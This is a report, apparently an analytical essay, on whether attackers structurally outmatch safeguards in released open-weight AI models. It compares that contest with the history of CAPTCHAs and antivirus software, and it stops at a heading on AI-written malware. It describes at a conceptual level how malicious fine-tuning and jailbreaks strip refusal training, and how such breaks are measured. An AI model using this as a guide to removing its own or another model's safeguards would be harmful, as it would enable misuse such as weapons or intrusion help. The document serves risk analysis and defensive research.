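# Whether attackers hold a structural advantage over safeguards in released model weights

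## What is being defended, and what an attacker's advantage would mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose numerical parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, consists almost entirely of weights, from a few billion in a small model to trillions in the largest. Training sets their values. To answer a prompt, a computer combines the text with the weights in a long chain of multiplications and additions, so anyone with the weights file and a powerful enough computer has the model. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers send prompts over the internet; these models are called closed, or hosted. Others publish the file. People often call the published models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI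 Risk Management Framework*, because most releases leave out the training data and the training code.

Published models trail the best hosted ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They also spread widely. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) counted more than three million monthly downloads of one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

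Developers of both kinds add safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from helping with tasks such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. These safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It is less clear whether the difference is inherent, because the attacker holds the file, or exists only because defenses are still at an early stage.

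### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a collection of trillions of words and word fragments. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples. At each step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. Developers use this procedure for refusal training, in which the examples show the model declining harmful requests. Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge in place. Anyone with the weights can run the same procedure with other examples. Researchers call this malicious fine-tuning when the purpose is to remove a safeguard or restore a capability the developer withheld.

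Some safeguards are built into a model's weights. These include refusal training, the removal of dangerous material from the data before training begins, and attempts to train a model so that later fine-tuning fails. A filter, by contrast, is a separate program that reads the prompt or the answer and blocks what it classifies as harmful. On a hosted service, the developer's server sends every message through the filter, but people who run the model on their own machines can leave it out. Casper and colleagues consider such tools valuable to ship alongside open weights but trivial for users to disable. The tools help a business that wants a safe product, but they do nothing against an attacker. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on biological risk, therefore starts from the premise that a safeguard on an open-weight model has to be in the weights, since a bad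 actor can remove any software around them.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defenses by when the defender applies them: before release, during later fine-tuning, or after fine-tuning as a repair. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers can use all three, but a developer that has published the weights doesn't control how others fine-tune them, so it can rely only on defenses it applied before release.

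### What full access gives the attacker

In this field, an attacker is anyone trying to undo a safeguard, including a researcher testing it. An attacker targeting a hosted model can send prompts and read answers, and every attempt passes through the developer's machines. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes how the company keeps customer data for 30 days for its hosted model Fable 5, monitors for successful attacks and shuts them down. The company expects someone to eventually find a broad jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and relies in part on detecting it.

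An attacker with released weights can try a method a thousand times on a private machine without anyone noticing. A failed attempt uses only computing time, since there is no account to lose. Tse and colleagues write that the developer can no longer monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace an instance of misuse to its source.

The attacker also chooses the method and the budget. In its threat model, the formal statement of what an opponent can do, *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker sees the weights and has full control over the data, objective and length of any further training. Attackers can also alter weights by means other than fine-tuning. The developer has to prepare for the whole range of alterations, because a single one that works is enough for the attacker.

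The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that most people who download a model have neither the skill nor the motive to do any of this. But Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model, which ordinary users can then download and run. For now, size is a better barrier than lack of skill, because running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

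Security engineers met a similar problem in hardware. In *Tamper Resistance*, Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn contrasted the security modules that banks keep under observation in a computer room with pay-TV smartcards, SIM cards and prepayment meter tokens, which an opponent can take home and work on unsupervised, using many copies. A hosted model is like the bank's module, and a released one is like the smartcard. The released model's position is somewhat worse, because a pay-TV company still controlled the broadcast and could send its customers new cards.

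### One move and no recall

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the language model WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required toxicity test. Several people had downloaded the model in the meantime and re-uploaded it to public sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, and Microsoft had no way to get it back.

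The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it after release and change it before restoring access. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which is irreversible. On June 12, 2026, the US government, apparently worried about a jailbreak, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the reasoning but disabled both models for all customers the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that the company restored global access about two weeks later, and according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, it had tightened the safeguards. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks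 of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) opens with the same episode, then turns to published weights, over which developers have no such control.

A developer can publish a better-protected version later, but it reaches only those who choose to install it, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one. This is why Tse and colleagues call open-weight release one-directional, meaning that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close it again.

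Irreversibility also means that the defender has to go first. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues examined how the order of moves, and whether the game repeats, matter when an attacker alters inputs to fool a classifier. A defender who goes second has a large advantage, because they can train a better model on samples of the actual attack. A defender who goes first, and only once, has to withstand every attack that might come, and anyone who releases weights is in this position. Zloczower and colleagues reject the idea that a developer could solve this by training the defense for longer, because the attacker sets their own training budget after the defense is final and can always increase it.

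The attacker can also wait, because downloaded weights don't change and can be attacked again with newer methods. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2021) showed the same weakness in privacy tools that subtly alter people's photographs before they go online, so that facial recognition systems trained on them fail. The altered photographs don't change once collected, while recognition methods improve, so a company that fails today can keep the pictures and try again with next year's model.

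### Three tests for "offense-dominant"

The language of offense and defense comes from the study of war, and people use it in several senses. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist, used "offense dominant" more loosely, for times when attacking is easier than usual, though perhaps still harder than defending. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other senses, including the extent of the damage and difficulty. Someone who calls open weights offense-dominant could mean any of these.

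In this report, a contest is offense-dominant if undoing a defense continues to take far fewer resources than building one, even when both sides act skillfully. Three tests help judge whether a contest meets this definition.

The cost test follows Glaser and Kaufmann. It uses the ratio R = B / D, where B is the least any attacker would have to spend to undo the safeguard and D is what the developer spends to add it, including any loss in the model's usefulness. An R far below one favors the attacker, but a safeguard with a low R can still stop some attackers. For example, one that costs $1 million to build and $100,000 to break (invented figures) has an R of 0.1 and shuts out everyone with less than $100,000.

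The last-move test identifies which side acts after seeing what the other has done. The repair test checks whether, after a successful attack, the defender can restore protection on the copies that attackers already have.

Released weights always fail the last-move and repair tests, because once the file is published the attacker moves last and the defender can't fix it. No advance in training methods changes that, so the attacker's advantage depends on how much effort it takes to break the safeguard. Someone who publishes an encrypted file also moves first, can't repair it, and faces unlimited private attempts to break it, but a good cipher holds because breaking it takes vastly more effort than using it. A released model is harder to protect. An encrypted file is meant to be useless without the key, whereas a released model has to work for everyone who downloads it, including the attacker.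 The safeguard must therefore block a few uses of a model that the attacker can run, inspect and retrain.

An attacker's advantage is structural if it follows from the setup and so holds for any defense of this kind. It is an advantage "so far" if it holds for the defenses that people have tried. A long run of failed defenses establishes an advantage so far, but is only weak evidence of a structural one. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, presents simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software flaws. In both, growing investment by both sides favors offense while investment is low and defense once it is high, so such a model would predict early losses for the defender. But defenders in these models can keep investing, whereas a release fixes the defense on the first day. The result therefore shows that early losses can be misleading,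 but not that defenders will recover here.

Another reason is that researchers hold attacks and defenses to different standards. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) observes that an attack paper succeeds by breaking one version of one model under favorable conditions, while readers expect a defense to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt. A published break may therefore be weak evidence about the next model. The lower standard is reasonable for the model that was broken, since a real attacker also needs only one success.

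Casper and colleagues, by contrast, make a claim that is structural. They write that anyone can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can only hope to make the work onerous. They say it is not yet clear whether developers can build in enough resistance to meaningfully hinder misuse.

### Measuring how long a safeguard holds

It is easy to stop a model from refusing if the attack can also ruin its abilities, but a model that agrees to everything and produces gibberish is of no use to an attacker. Researchers therefore count an attack as successful only if the model stays capable. Hossain and colleagues require that the safeguards weaken while general abilities largely survive, and in their main comparisons they allow a relative loss of at most 10 percent on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They found that without such a limit, some altered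 models looked dangerous because they complied often, but had lost much of the ability that would make them dangerous. Under this condition, a defense succeeds if the harmful behavior does not come back or if it comes back only in a model too damaged to use.

Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to get past a safeguard under that condition, and it is most commonly measured in training steps. Steps are easy to count and let researchers compare two defenses on the same model. They are hard to convert into other measures of effort, because a step on a large model takes far more computation than a step on a small one. Thousands of steps can also sound like more effort than they are. Casper and colleagues note that they may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

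Dollars are closer to what an attacker cares about. The circumvention cost of a safeguard is the money, compute and skill needed to undo it while keeping the model useful. The attacker picks the method, so the cheapest one that works sets this cost, and experiments can only put an upper bound on it. An attack that succeeds for $500 shows that the cost is at most $500, but one that fails at $500 doesn't show that the cost is higher, because a better attack may cost less. The figure is also imprecise. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* concedes that a safeguard doesn't break at a clear moment, since dangerous ability returns by degrees and researchers measure it with stand-in tests.

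The third measure is survival time, the calendar time from a defense's publication or release to the first public demonstration that it fails. It reflects changes that the other two measures miss, such as cheaper computing and better methods, and it suits anyone who regards a safeguard as a way to gain time for other precautions. But it also depends on how many people try to break the defense, which may survive for years because it is strong or because nobody tested it. Survival time also doesn't account for attacks that succeed in private.

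### Whether release does harm on balance

The contest discussed here is between a developer and someone trying to undo the developer's safeguard. Whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders in society at large is a different question, though it is discussed in the same terms. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) address that broader question in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*. They treat society as the party at risk and list six groups of factors that influence the balance, including safeguards, a model's raw capability, who can get access to it, and the social conditions it enters. They add that the same system can favor offense in one field and defense in another.

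Releasing a model's weights can do more good than harm even if its safeguards are easy to remove. Open weights let outsiders audit a model, let hospitals and firms keep sensitive data on their own premises, and let security teams search their own systems for flaws. If attackers can already get similar capabilities elsewhere, removing the model's safeguards gives them little more. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) applies this reasoning to the lab's own model, Inkling. Before release, the lab fine-tuned Inkling to bring out its worst-case capabilities. It concluded from this and other tests that publication was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. That conclusion does not depend on Inkling still refusing harmful requests after release. For more capable models, the lab calls the net effect on security uncertain, because the same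 skill can help defenders find flaws to patch and intruders find flaws to exploit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that some models might enable acute misuse if developers release their weights, even with safeguards in place.

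## CAPTCHAs: a puzzle defense broken repeatedly over two decades

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to check that a visitor is a person and not a program. The name is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Early CAPTCHAs showed a distorted word for the visitor to type. Later ones show a grid of photographs, and the visitor selects every square that contains an object such as a bus. CAPTCHAs protect websites, not models, but they are a useful first case because their designers assumed, as a publisher of weights must, that the attacker knows how the defense works, and because researchers have published breaks since 2002, with dates and success rates.

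Websites needed the puzzles to block bots, which are programs that pose as users. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) describes an online poll from November 1999 on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. Each school finished with more than 21,000 votes, and no other school reached 1,000. Bots did more harm to email companies, opening thousands of free accounts a minute and sending junk mail from them.

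### A bet on unsolved problems in AI

Von Ahn and his colleagues wanted to put such tests on the same footing as cryptography. Cryptographers cannot prove that nobody will ever factor large numbers quickly, so they assume it and show that breaking their cipher would require fast factoring. The 2003 paper replaces factoring with an unsolved AI problem. Under its definition of a CAPTCHA, at least a share α of people must pass with a probability above β, and anyone with a program that passes with a probability above η must be able to turn that program into a solution to a hard AI problem. "Hard" means only that no current program solves the problem and that AI researchers agree it is difficult.

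The paper calls this a win-win situation. If nobody can write a program that passes, the website has a working test, and if somebody can, a problem that AI researchers wanted solved has been solved. The paper treats the second outcome as a real possibility, since researchers had eventually solved most AI problems that were precisely stated and publicized, including chess.

They also saw that an AI problem, unlike factoring, can't be made harder at will. Someone who fears that computers can factor 1,024-bit numbers can move to 2,048 bits. For AI problems, they proposed repetition instead. If the best program passes 10 percent of the time, requiring it to solve two puzzles in a row cuts that to 1 percent. People make mistakes too, so the site has to forgive some wrong answers, and the number of puzzles it needs grows in proportion to 1/(β − η)², where β is the human success rate and η is the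 program's. When the gap between the two shrinks from 80 percentage points to 8, a visitor faces about a hundred times as many puzzles, and when it closes, no number is enough.

A CAPTCHA, however, only has to resist programs that exist when it is used. A visitor must answer within a short while, so a program written next year cannot pass a test set today, and by then the site can be using a different problem. Von Ahn and colleagues contrast this with encrypted messages, many of which must stay secret for years and so have to withstand programs that do not exist yet. Safeguards in published weights also have to withstand attacks developed after release.

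### Twenty-four years of breaks

Mori and Malik had already broken Yahoo's puzzle, which the 2003 paper uses as an illustration, by the time that paper came out. Their project page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, lists press reports from November and December 2002. *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003) describes a program that read EZ-Gimpy, the single distorted word on Yahoo's sign-up page, 92 percent of the time. On the harder Gimpy, which asks for three words out of about seven, it succeeded 33 percent of the time. They concluded that Yahoo could no longer use its test to keep bots out. Because the code that generates the puzzles was public, they had a practically endless supply to practice on, just as someone who has downloaded a model can practice attacks on it practically without limit.

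Microsoft introduced its own CAPTCHA on Hotmail in 2002. A team with experts in machine learning, document processing and security kept improving it, and the company filed three patent applications. The goal was for automated programs to succeed in no more than 1 in 10,000 attempts. In the summer of 2007, Yan and El Ahmad found an attack on the version then in use. They estimated in *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* (2008) that it would succeed about 60 percent of the time, 6,000 times as often as the goal allowed. They told Microsoft in September 2007 and, at its request, kept the attack confidential until April 10, 2008.

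Criminals may already have been breaking Microsoft's CAPTCHA with software. Virus Bulletin's *Live Mail CAPTCHA system bypassed* reported in February 2008 that spammers had a program that opened Microsoft accounts automatically, probably running on a large botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Yan and El Ahmad were less sure that software solved the puzzles, because the bot sent each one to a remote server, where people could have been typing the answers. Microsoft reworked its test, but researchers at the security company Websense then found that spammers had got past the new version too, according to eWeek's *Microsoft's CAPTCHA Takes Another Blow as Hackers Look to Abuse Hotmail*.

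The Microsoft case also shows a gap in the win-win argument. Yan and El Ahmad describe their attack as simple and cheap. It exploited the way this one puzzle was drawn and made little progress on the general problem of reading distorted text, so Microsoft lost its test with little gain for AI research. By the 2003 definition, the puzzle had never been a CAPTCHA, since beating it did not require solving that hard problem. But the definition is of little help to a website, which usually learns whether its puzzle meets it only when somebody breaks the puzzle.

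In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) tested one program on 15 schemes from popular websites and broke 13. As far as they knew, nobody had reported breaking any of the 15 before. They counted a scheme as broken if the program solved it at least 1 percent of the time, because they thought the goal of limiting programs to 1 success in 10,000 attempts was too ambitious. Most of the results did not depend on this threshold. The program solved five schemes at least half the time, four between 25 and 49 percent of the time, two between 10 and 24 percent, and two less than 10 percent. Seven of the 13 required no new algorithm. The two schemes it did not break were Google's own and reCAPTCHA, a service that Google had bought and that supplied puzzles to many other sites.

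Google itself ended that exception in December 2013, when Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues reported, in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 99.8 percent accuracy on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text. They had built the system to read house numbers in street photographs, so in this case the win-win argument held, because the work that defeated the test also solved a useful problem. A year later, in *Are you a robot?* (2014), Google told website owners that distorted text alone was "no longer a dependable test". Bursztein and his co-authors now warn, on their page for their paper, that the design advice for text puzzles at the end of their study is obsolete.

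With that announcement, Google moved to photographs. In 2016, Suphannee Sivakorn and two colleagues solved the new image puzzles 70.78 percent of the time. Other researchers reported near-perfect success rates in 2024, and in 2025 a team using a commercial AI model solved 60.7 percent of puzzles across 26 types of CAPTCHA. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) cite these figures in their review of earlier work in *Robot Visions*, which also contains the most recent result. In September 2026, they reported that their program had passed 463 of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions, or 92.6 percent. It ran on an ordinary laptop, using free, downloadable models that had not been trained on CAPTCHAs. The median successful session took 57 seconds.

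The program was much worse at single puzzles than its success rate across whole sessions suggests. Under strict scoring, it solved 58 percent of one type of grid and 43.5 percent of the other. It still passed most sessions because reCAPTCHA accepts answers with small mistakes and lets a visitor try again. Nearly all the 37 failed sessions ran to the experiment's limit of 20 puzzles. Sivakorn and Gottlieb attribute this in one place to Google's system continuing to rate the visitor as suspicious, and in another to the harder type of grid. Both could be true if suspicious visitors get more of the harder grids. The 500 sessions included both demonstration pages and real login pages, so the success rate on real sites alone may differ.

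The table gives the interval between deployment and public break, as far as the dates allow.

| Puzzle | In use since | First public break | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo's EZ-Gimpy | 2000 at the earliest | November 2002 | under three years |
| Microsoft's text puzzle | 2002 | April 2008 (found in summer 2007) | about six years, or five to discovery |
| The 13 schemes that Bursztein and colleagues beat | various dates | October 2011 | unknown |
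| reCAPTCHA's hardest text | 2007, when the service began | December 2013 | six to seven years, over several versions |
| reCAPTCHA's image grids | December 2014 | 2016 | one to two years |

The long intervals make the defense look more durable than it was, because Microsoft and reCAPTCHA kept changing their puzzles and no single version lasted for six years. In December 2009, for instance, an independent developer released a program that read 18 percent of the reCAPTCHA puzzles then in use and 30 percent of those from early 2008. By late January 2010 reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles again, and nobody updated the program to match.

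### What a human answer costs

That episode comes from *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010), a study of the CAPTCHA-solving business. By then, people rather than software did most of the solving. When a customer's program met a CAPTCHA, it sent the picture to a solving service, which passed it to a worker, often in Bangladesh, China, India or Vietnam, who typed the answer. The researchers bought answers from eight services for up to five months, sending most of them about 28,000 puzzles. The median answer came back in 14 seconds, and at all but one of the services 86 to 89 percent of the answers were right.

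Pay for solving CAPTCHAs fell quickly. In 2007, advertisements offered workers as much as $10 for a thousand puzzles. By mid-2009 a typical offer was $1, and by 2010 it was 75 cents, with some workers earning 50. Customers paid between $1 and $20 a thousand, depending on the service. Pay has not recovered. When the security company F5 had someone sign up as a worker at one large service, the pay was about 40 cents a thousand, or $1.92 for an eight-hour day at six seconds a puzzle.

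These prices limit what any CAPTCHA could do. At $1 a thousand, a puzzle adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of an email account, so it stops only attackers who value the account at less than that. Making the puzzle harder for machines does not raise this limit. A site could raise it by making the puzzle slower for people, but its customers would lose the same time. Paid solving is also neither of the two outcomes that von Ahn and colleagues allowed for, because the bots get in and the AI problem stays unsolved.

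For years human labor was also often cheaper than software. Motoyama and colleagues give the example of a program that costs $10,000 to write and solves 30 percent of puzzles correctly. If human workers charge 50 cents per thousand puzzles, the program would have to make more than 65 million attempts to recover its cost, and the website would probably have changed the puzzle by then. Some AI solvers are still more expensive than people. The commercial model in the 2025 study cost $24 per thousand puzzles. Sivakorn and Gottlieb also tested a commercial AI assistant, which cost an average of 15 cents for each grid of the easier type and 27 cents for each of the harder type. Their laptop program uses only a trace of electricity per puzzle and has no other per-puzzle cost.

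### How websites stayed in business

More than a quarter of the million most popular websites still use CAPTCHAs, according to figures that Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite. CAPTCHAs have survived being broken repeatedly because websites could always respond with another measure.

The simplest response to a solver was a new puzzle. Motoyama and colleagues argue that this gave websites an advantage that defenders against spam and viruses lack. Spammers and virus writers produce new specimens that defenders have to recognize, and recognizing them is nearly always harder than producing them. With CAPTCHAs, the site produces the puzzles and the attacker has to recognize what is in them. Writing a solver took scarce skill (one developer wanted $6,500 for a copy of his), and a careful site could retire the puzzle as soon as the solver came into wide use. Some sites kept a spare puzzle ready, as Bursztein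 and colleagues also advised. The owner of one solving service told Motoyama and colleagues that he had tried software and found it "a big waste of time" because each new solver stopped working too soon. On the cost test from the previous section, machine solving in 2010 probably favored the defender, and Motoyama and colleagues concluded that conscientious sites had largely won that part of the contest.

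They added that a technological breakthrough could reverse this, which has now happened. They had assumed that each new puzzle needs a new solver, but a general-purpose vision model can take on a new picture puzzle with little or no new engineering. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) simulated a site that changed its images every month for a year, and the solver recovered every time.

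Websites also limited attempts, and many forums blocked an internet address after five to seven wrong answers. If a program passes a puzzle with probability p and the tries are independent, its chance of passing at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A program that met Microsoft's goal of 1 in 10,000 would have a 0.05 percent chance in five tries. At 18 percent per puzzle the chance is 63 percent, and at the 43.5 percent of Sivakorn and Gottlieb's weaker model it is 94 percent. A limit is therefore effective when programs rarely solve the puzzle but does little when they often do, and a botnet weakens it further by spreading the tries over thousands of addresses. Failed attempts also helped operators detect solvers, because they lowered the site's overall success rate.

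The defense that has held up best hardly involves a puzzle. In 2013 Google began to score visitors on their behavior before, during and after the test. Since late 2014 many people have only had to tick a box, and a later version of reCAPTCHA shows no test at all and gives the website a score between 0 and 1. The score draws on signals such as cookies, browsing history and the age of a Google account. The data and the scoring stay on Google's servers, so an attacker can see the result but not how Google reached it. Von Ahn and colleagues would not have called this a CAPTCHA, because they required a CAPTCHA's code to be public and ruled out any test that relied on a secret database.

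However, visitors whom the scoring does not trust still get a picture puzzle as a second chance. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's program always got in this way, using fresh browsers with no history and no Google account. They call the puzzle the weakest link in the chain. *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010), a blog post about the Motoyama study, quotes the study's more favorable conclusion that CAPTCHAs add friction to an attacker's business and so spare the site some of the cost of heavier defenses behind them. CAPTCHAs still serve this purpose after they are broken, provided the site has other defenses behind them.

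### Which replies a publisher of weights has

A company that hosts a model can do everything these websites did, but a publisher of weights can do very little of it. When a website introduced a new puzzle, it applied to every visitor at once, including attackers, but releasing a new model doesn't change the copies attackers already have.

Released weights remove limits on attempts, because attackers can run the model on their own machines. On a site that allows five tries, a program that succeeds at Microsoft's target rate of 1 in 10,000 almost never gets in. On a private machine, an attacker with the same odds has an even chance of success after about 6,900 tries. This calculation assumes that tries are independent, which attacks on a model are not, and a safeguard could in principle withstand every known method however often the attacker repeats it. But a safeguard that fails only rarely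 is little use when attempts are unlimited and cheap. Success is also worth more to the attacker, because a model's safeguards stay off once the attacker removes them, whereas passing a CAPTCHA gives the attacker only one account.

Publishers can't rely on reputation scoring to protect released weights either. A publisher could check the identity of everyone who downloads the weights, but that control would end once someone passed the file on, as happened with WizardLM 2. The publisher also can't keep anything like Google's hidden scoring, because the file contains everything needed to run the model.

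The CAPTCHA experience applies to model weights only before release. Google's own researchers broke reCAPTCHA's hardest text, and the company then had time to move its customers to something else. A developer can likewise attack its own model and withhold the weights if the safeguard fails.

CAPTCHA designers had the harder task in one respect, because their puzzles had to stay easy for people. *Captcha Robustness* (Yan and El Ahmad, 2011) gives the usual goal as a machine success rate of at most 0.01 percent and a human success rate of at least 90 percent. Designers were already falling short of the human target in 2010, when Motoyama and colleagues found that people solved 75 to 90 percent of reCAPTCHA's puzzles correctly. More distortion would have shut out more customers, so human eyesight limited how hard the puzzles could be, while machine vision was improving toward that limit. Goodfellow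 and colleagues judged that their system matched human operators and in some cases beat them. At that point, no distorted-text puzzle could have kept machines out while letting people in.

This limit does not apply to a safeguard in a model's weights. Nobody has to be able to undo the safeguard, so a developer can make it as hard to undo as the mathematics allows. The steady decline of CAPTCHAs is therefore poor evidence that every weight-level safeguard must fail too. The nearest equivalent limit is that the model has to stay useful. A developer that wants to block help with biological weapons still wants the model to answer a medical student's questions about viruses, and the more closely the two kinds of knowledge are related, the harder it is to block one without losing the other.

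## Malware and antivirus: a contest in which both sides can update

Malware is software written to harm the people whose computers it runs on, for instance by stealing their passwords or encrypting their files for ransom. Antivirus software tries to recognize and block it. Antivirus vendors have the harder side of the contest that Motoyama and colleagues described, because they have to recognize what attackers produce. They have stayed in business anyway, largely because they can update their products after selling them. A publisher of model weights cannot update them after release, so the contest between malware and antivirus software gives some idea of how much that ability matters.

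### Three ways to recognize a malicious program

Signature detection checks a file against signatures of known malware. The simplest signature is a hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if any part of the file does. Other signatures match a fragment of code or the address of a server that the malware contacts. Checking signatures is fast, and a match is strong evidence that a file is malicious, but someone has to find and analyze the malware before a vendor can add its signature.

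Behavioral detection monitors what a program does when it runs, either on the user's machine or in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can't do damage. A program that tampers with other programs' memory or secretly sets itself to restart is suspicious even if nobody has seen the file before.

In machine-learned detection, the vendor trains a classifier on large collections of harmful and harmless files. The classifier uses a new file's structure and behavior to estimate how closely it resembles malware. The security company Arctic Wolf, which sells all three kinds of detection, recommends this kind for cases where no signature matches and no suspicious act is strong enough evidence by itself. The vendor has to retrain the classifier as malware changes.

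Malware authors respond mainly by changing how a program looks. They buy tools called packers, which change a file's contents without changing what the program does, so a signature of the old file no longer matches. Behavior is harder to change, because malware that steals passwords has to read them and send them somewhere.

### Why no program can detect every virus

A virus, in the strict sense, is a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), Cohen proved that no program can tell viruses from all other programs without error. He included the result in a 1987 journal article, *Computer Viruses*.

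The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a detector D correctly classifies every program as a virus or not a virus. Someone can then write a program C that contains D and runs D on C. If D classifies C as a virus, C does nothing; otherwise, C infects other programs. D is wrong in both cases, so no detector can always be right.

Detecting viruses by their behavior runs into the same problem. Cohen pointed out that a virus uses the same system services as ordinary software, so a detector has to separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. His example was a compiler, which turns source code into runnable software. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus under his definition, even though that is a legitimate use. Whether a run does harm depends on the compiler's input, and judging that input means detecting a virus by its appearance again. 3OHA's blog post *Two impossibility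 results in computer virology* (2024) pairs Cohen's theorem with a later, stronger result, that some viruses cannot be detected by any error-free method.

These theorems rule out a perfect detector, but users don't need one. If D flags C as a virus, C then does no harm, so the flag is a false alarm, but few people would mind losing C. Cohen himself suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses in order to catch most viruses.

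The proof also applies to one detector at a time. C defeats the detector that it contains, but the vendor can write a new detector that recognizes C, and somebody can then build another program around the new one. Cohen illustrated this with a virus whose first line is always 1234567. A program that checks the first line stops the virus, until its author changes the line to 123456. Any given virus is detectable and any given detector is beatable, so he expected viruses and defenses to coexist, with an outcome that nobody could predict except in the simplest cases. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, wrote that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that defenders should aim for methods that work well in practice. How well they work depends a great deal on how quickly each side replaces what the other has beaten. (The theorems are about programs; a proved limit on one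 defense for model weights comes up in a later section.)

### How fast criminals repackage

Detailed measurements of the attackers' speed come from the pay-per-install trade, in which criminals pay a service to put their malware on other people's computers. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011), Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four of these services between August 2010 and February 2011. Each service spreads a small program called a downloader, which then fetches the customers' malware. The researchers wrote programs that imitated the downloaders and used them to collect more than a million files, of which 9,153 were distinct.

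In August 2010, distributors repackaged a malware family (a group of closely related programs) every 11 days on average. For ten of the most common families, the average was 6.5 days, but two slow families raise that average, and the median is just under three days. The distributors of Securitysuite, a fake antivirus program, changed the file more than twice a day. The Zlob service apparently repackaged its downloader for each request. When Caballero and colleagues requested it 27 times in a row, they received 27 different working files.

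A signature that matches only one exact file was therefore often out of date within days. Signatures based on behavior lasted longer. The researchers wrote a set describing the network traffic of malware they had collected in August, and it classified 92 percent of that month's downloads. Without any changes, it classified 86 percent of September's and 77 percent of October's. Coverage fell partly because the services took on new customers and partly because existing customers changed what their malware did.

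### How fast antivirus engines respond

Researchers usually study the vendors' side through VirusTotal, a website that scans each submitted file with more than 70 antivirus engines. *A Deep Dive into the VirusTotal File Feed* (2023) counted 235 million different files in a year, or about 640,000 a day, though not all of them were malicious.

*Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (Haq, Abhishta and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,500 recent malware files for 90 days. On the first day, an average of about 64 percent of antivirus engines flagged a file as malicious. The share rose to almost 69 percent within 30 days and then stayed flat, which the paper attributes to engines adding new malware to their lists mainly in the first month. But the scans began four to eleven days after people submitted the files to a public malware collection, so the study would have missed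 the vendors' quickest responses.

If distributors still repackage malware as often as they did in 2010, they may replace a file several times in the month that slower engines take to list it. Users then depend on engines that recognize new files early, and engines differ widely. Haq and colleagues compared 87 engines on the 20 most common malware families. Nine detected more than 95 percent of the files on average, while the median engine detected 72 percent. In their simulations, an organization gained a lot by combining three to seven engines and little by adding more.

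It is also unclear what would count as the engines settling on a verdict. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, had 65 engines scan 14,423 new files every day for more than a year. Over half of the changes in verdict reversed the next day. Every engine kept its first verdict to the end for only 9 percent of the files, or 43 percent with the 15 most changeable engines left out. Most changes came after a vendor updated its engine. Combined verdicts were much steadier. When a file was counted as malicious once two engines flagged it, the verdict changed for about 3 percent of the files. Zhu and colleagues warn that a steady verdict can still be wrong.

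### Malware that AI writes or rewrites

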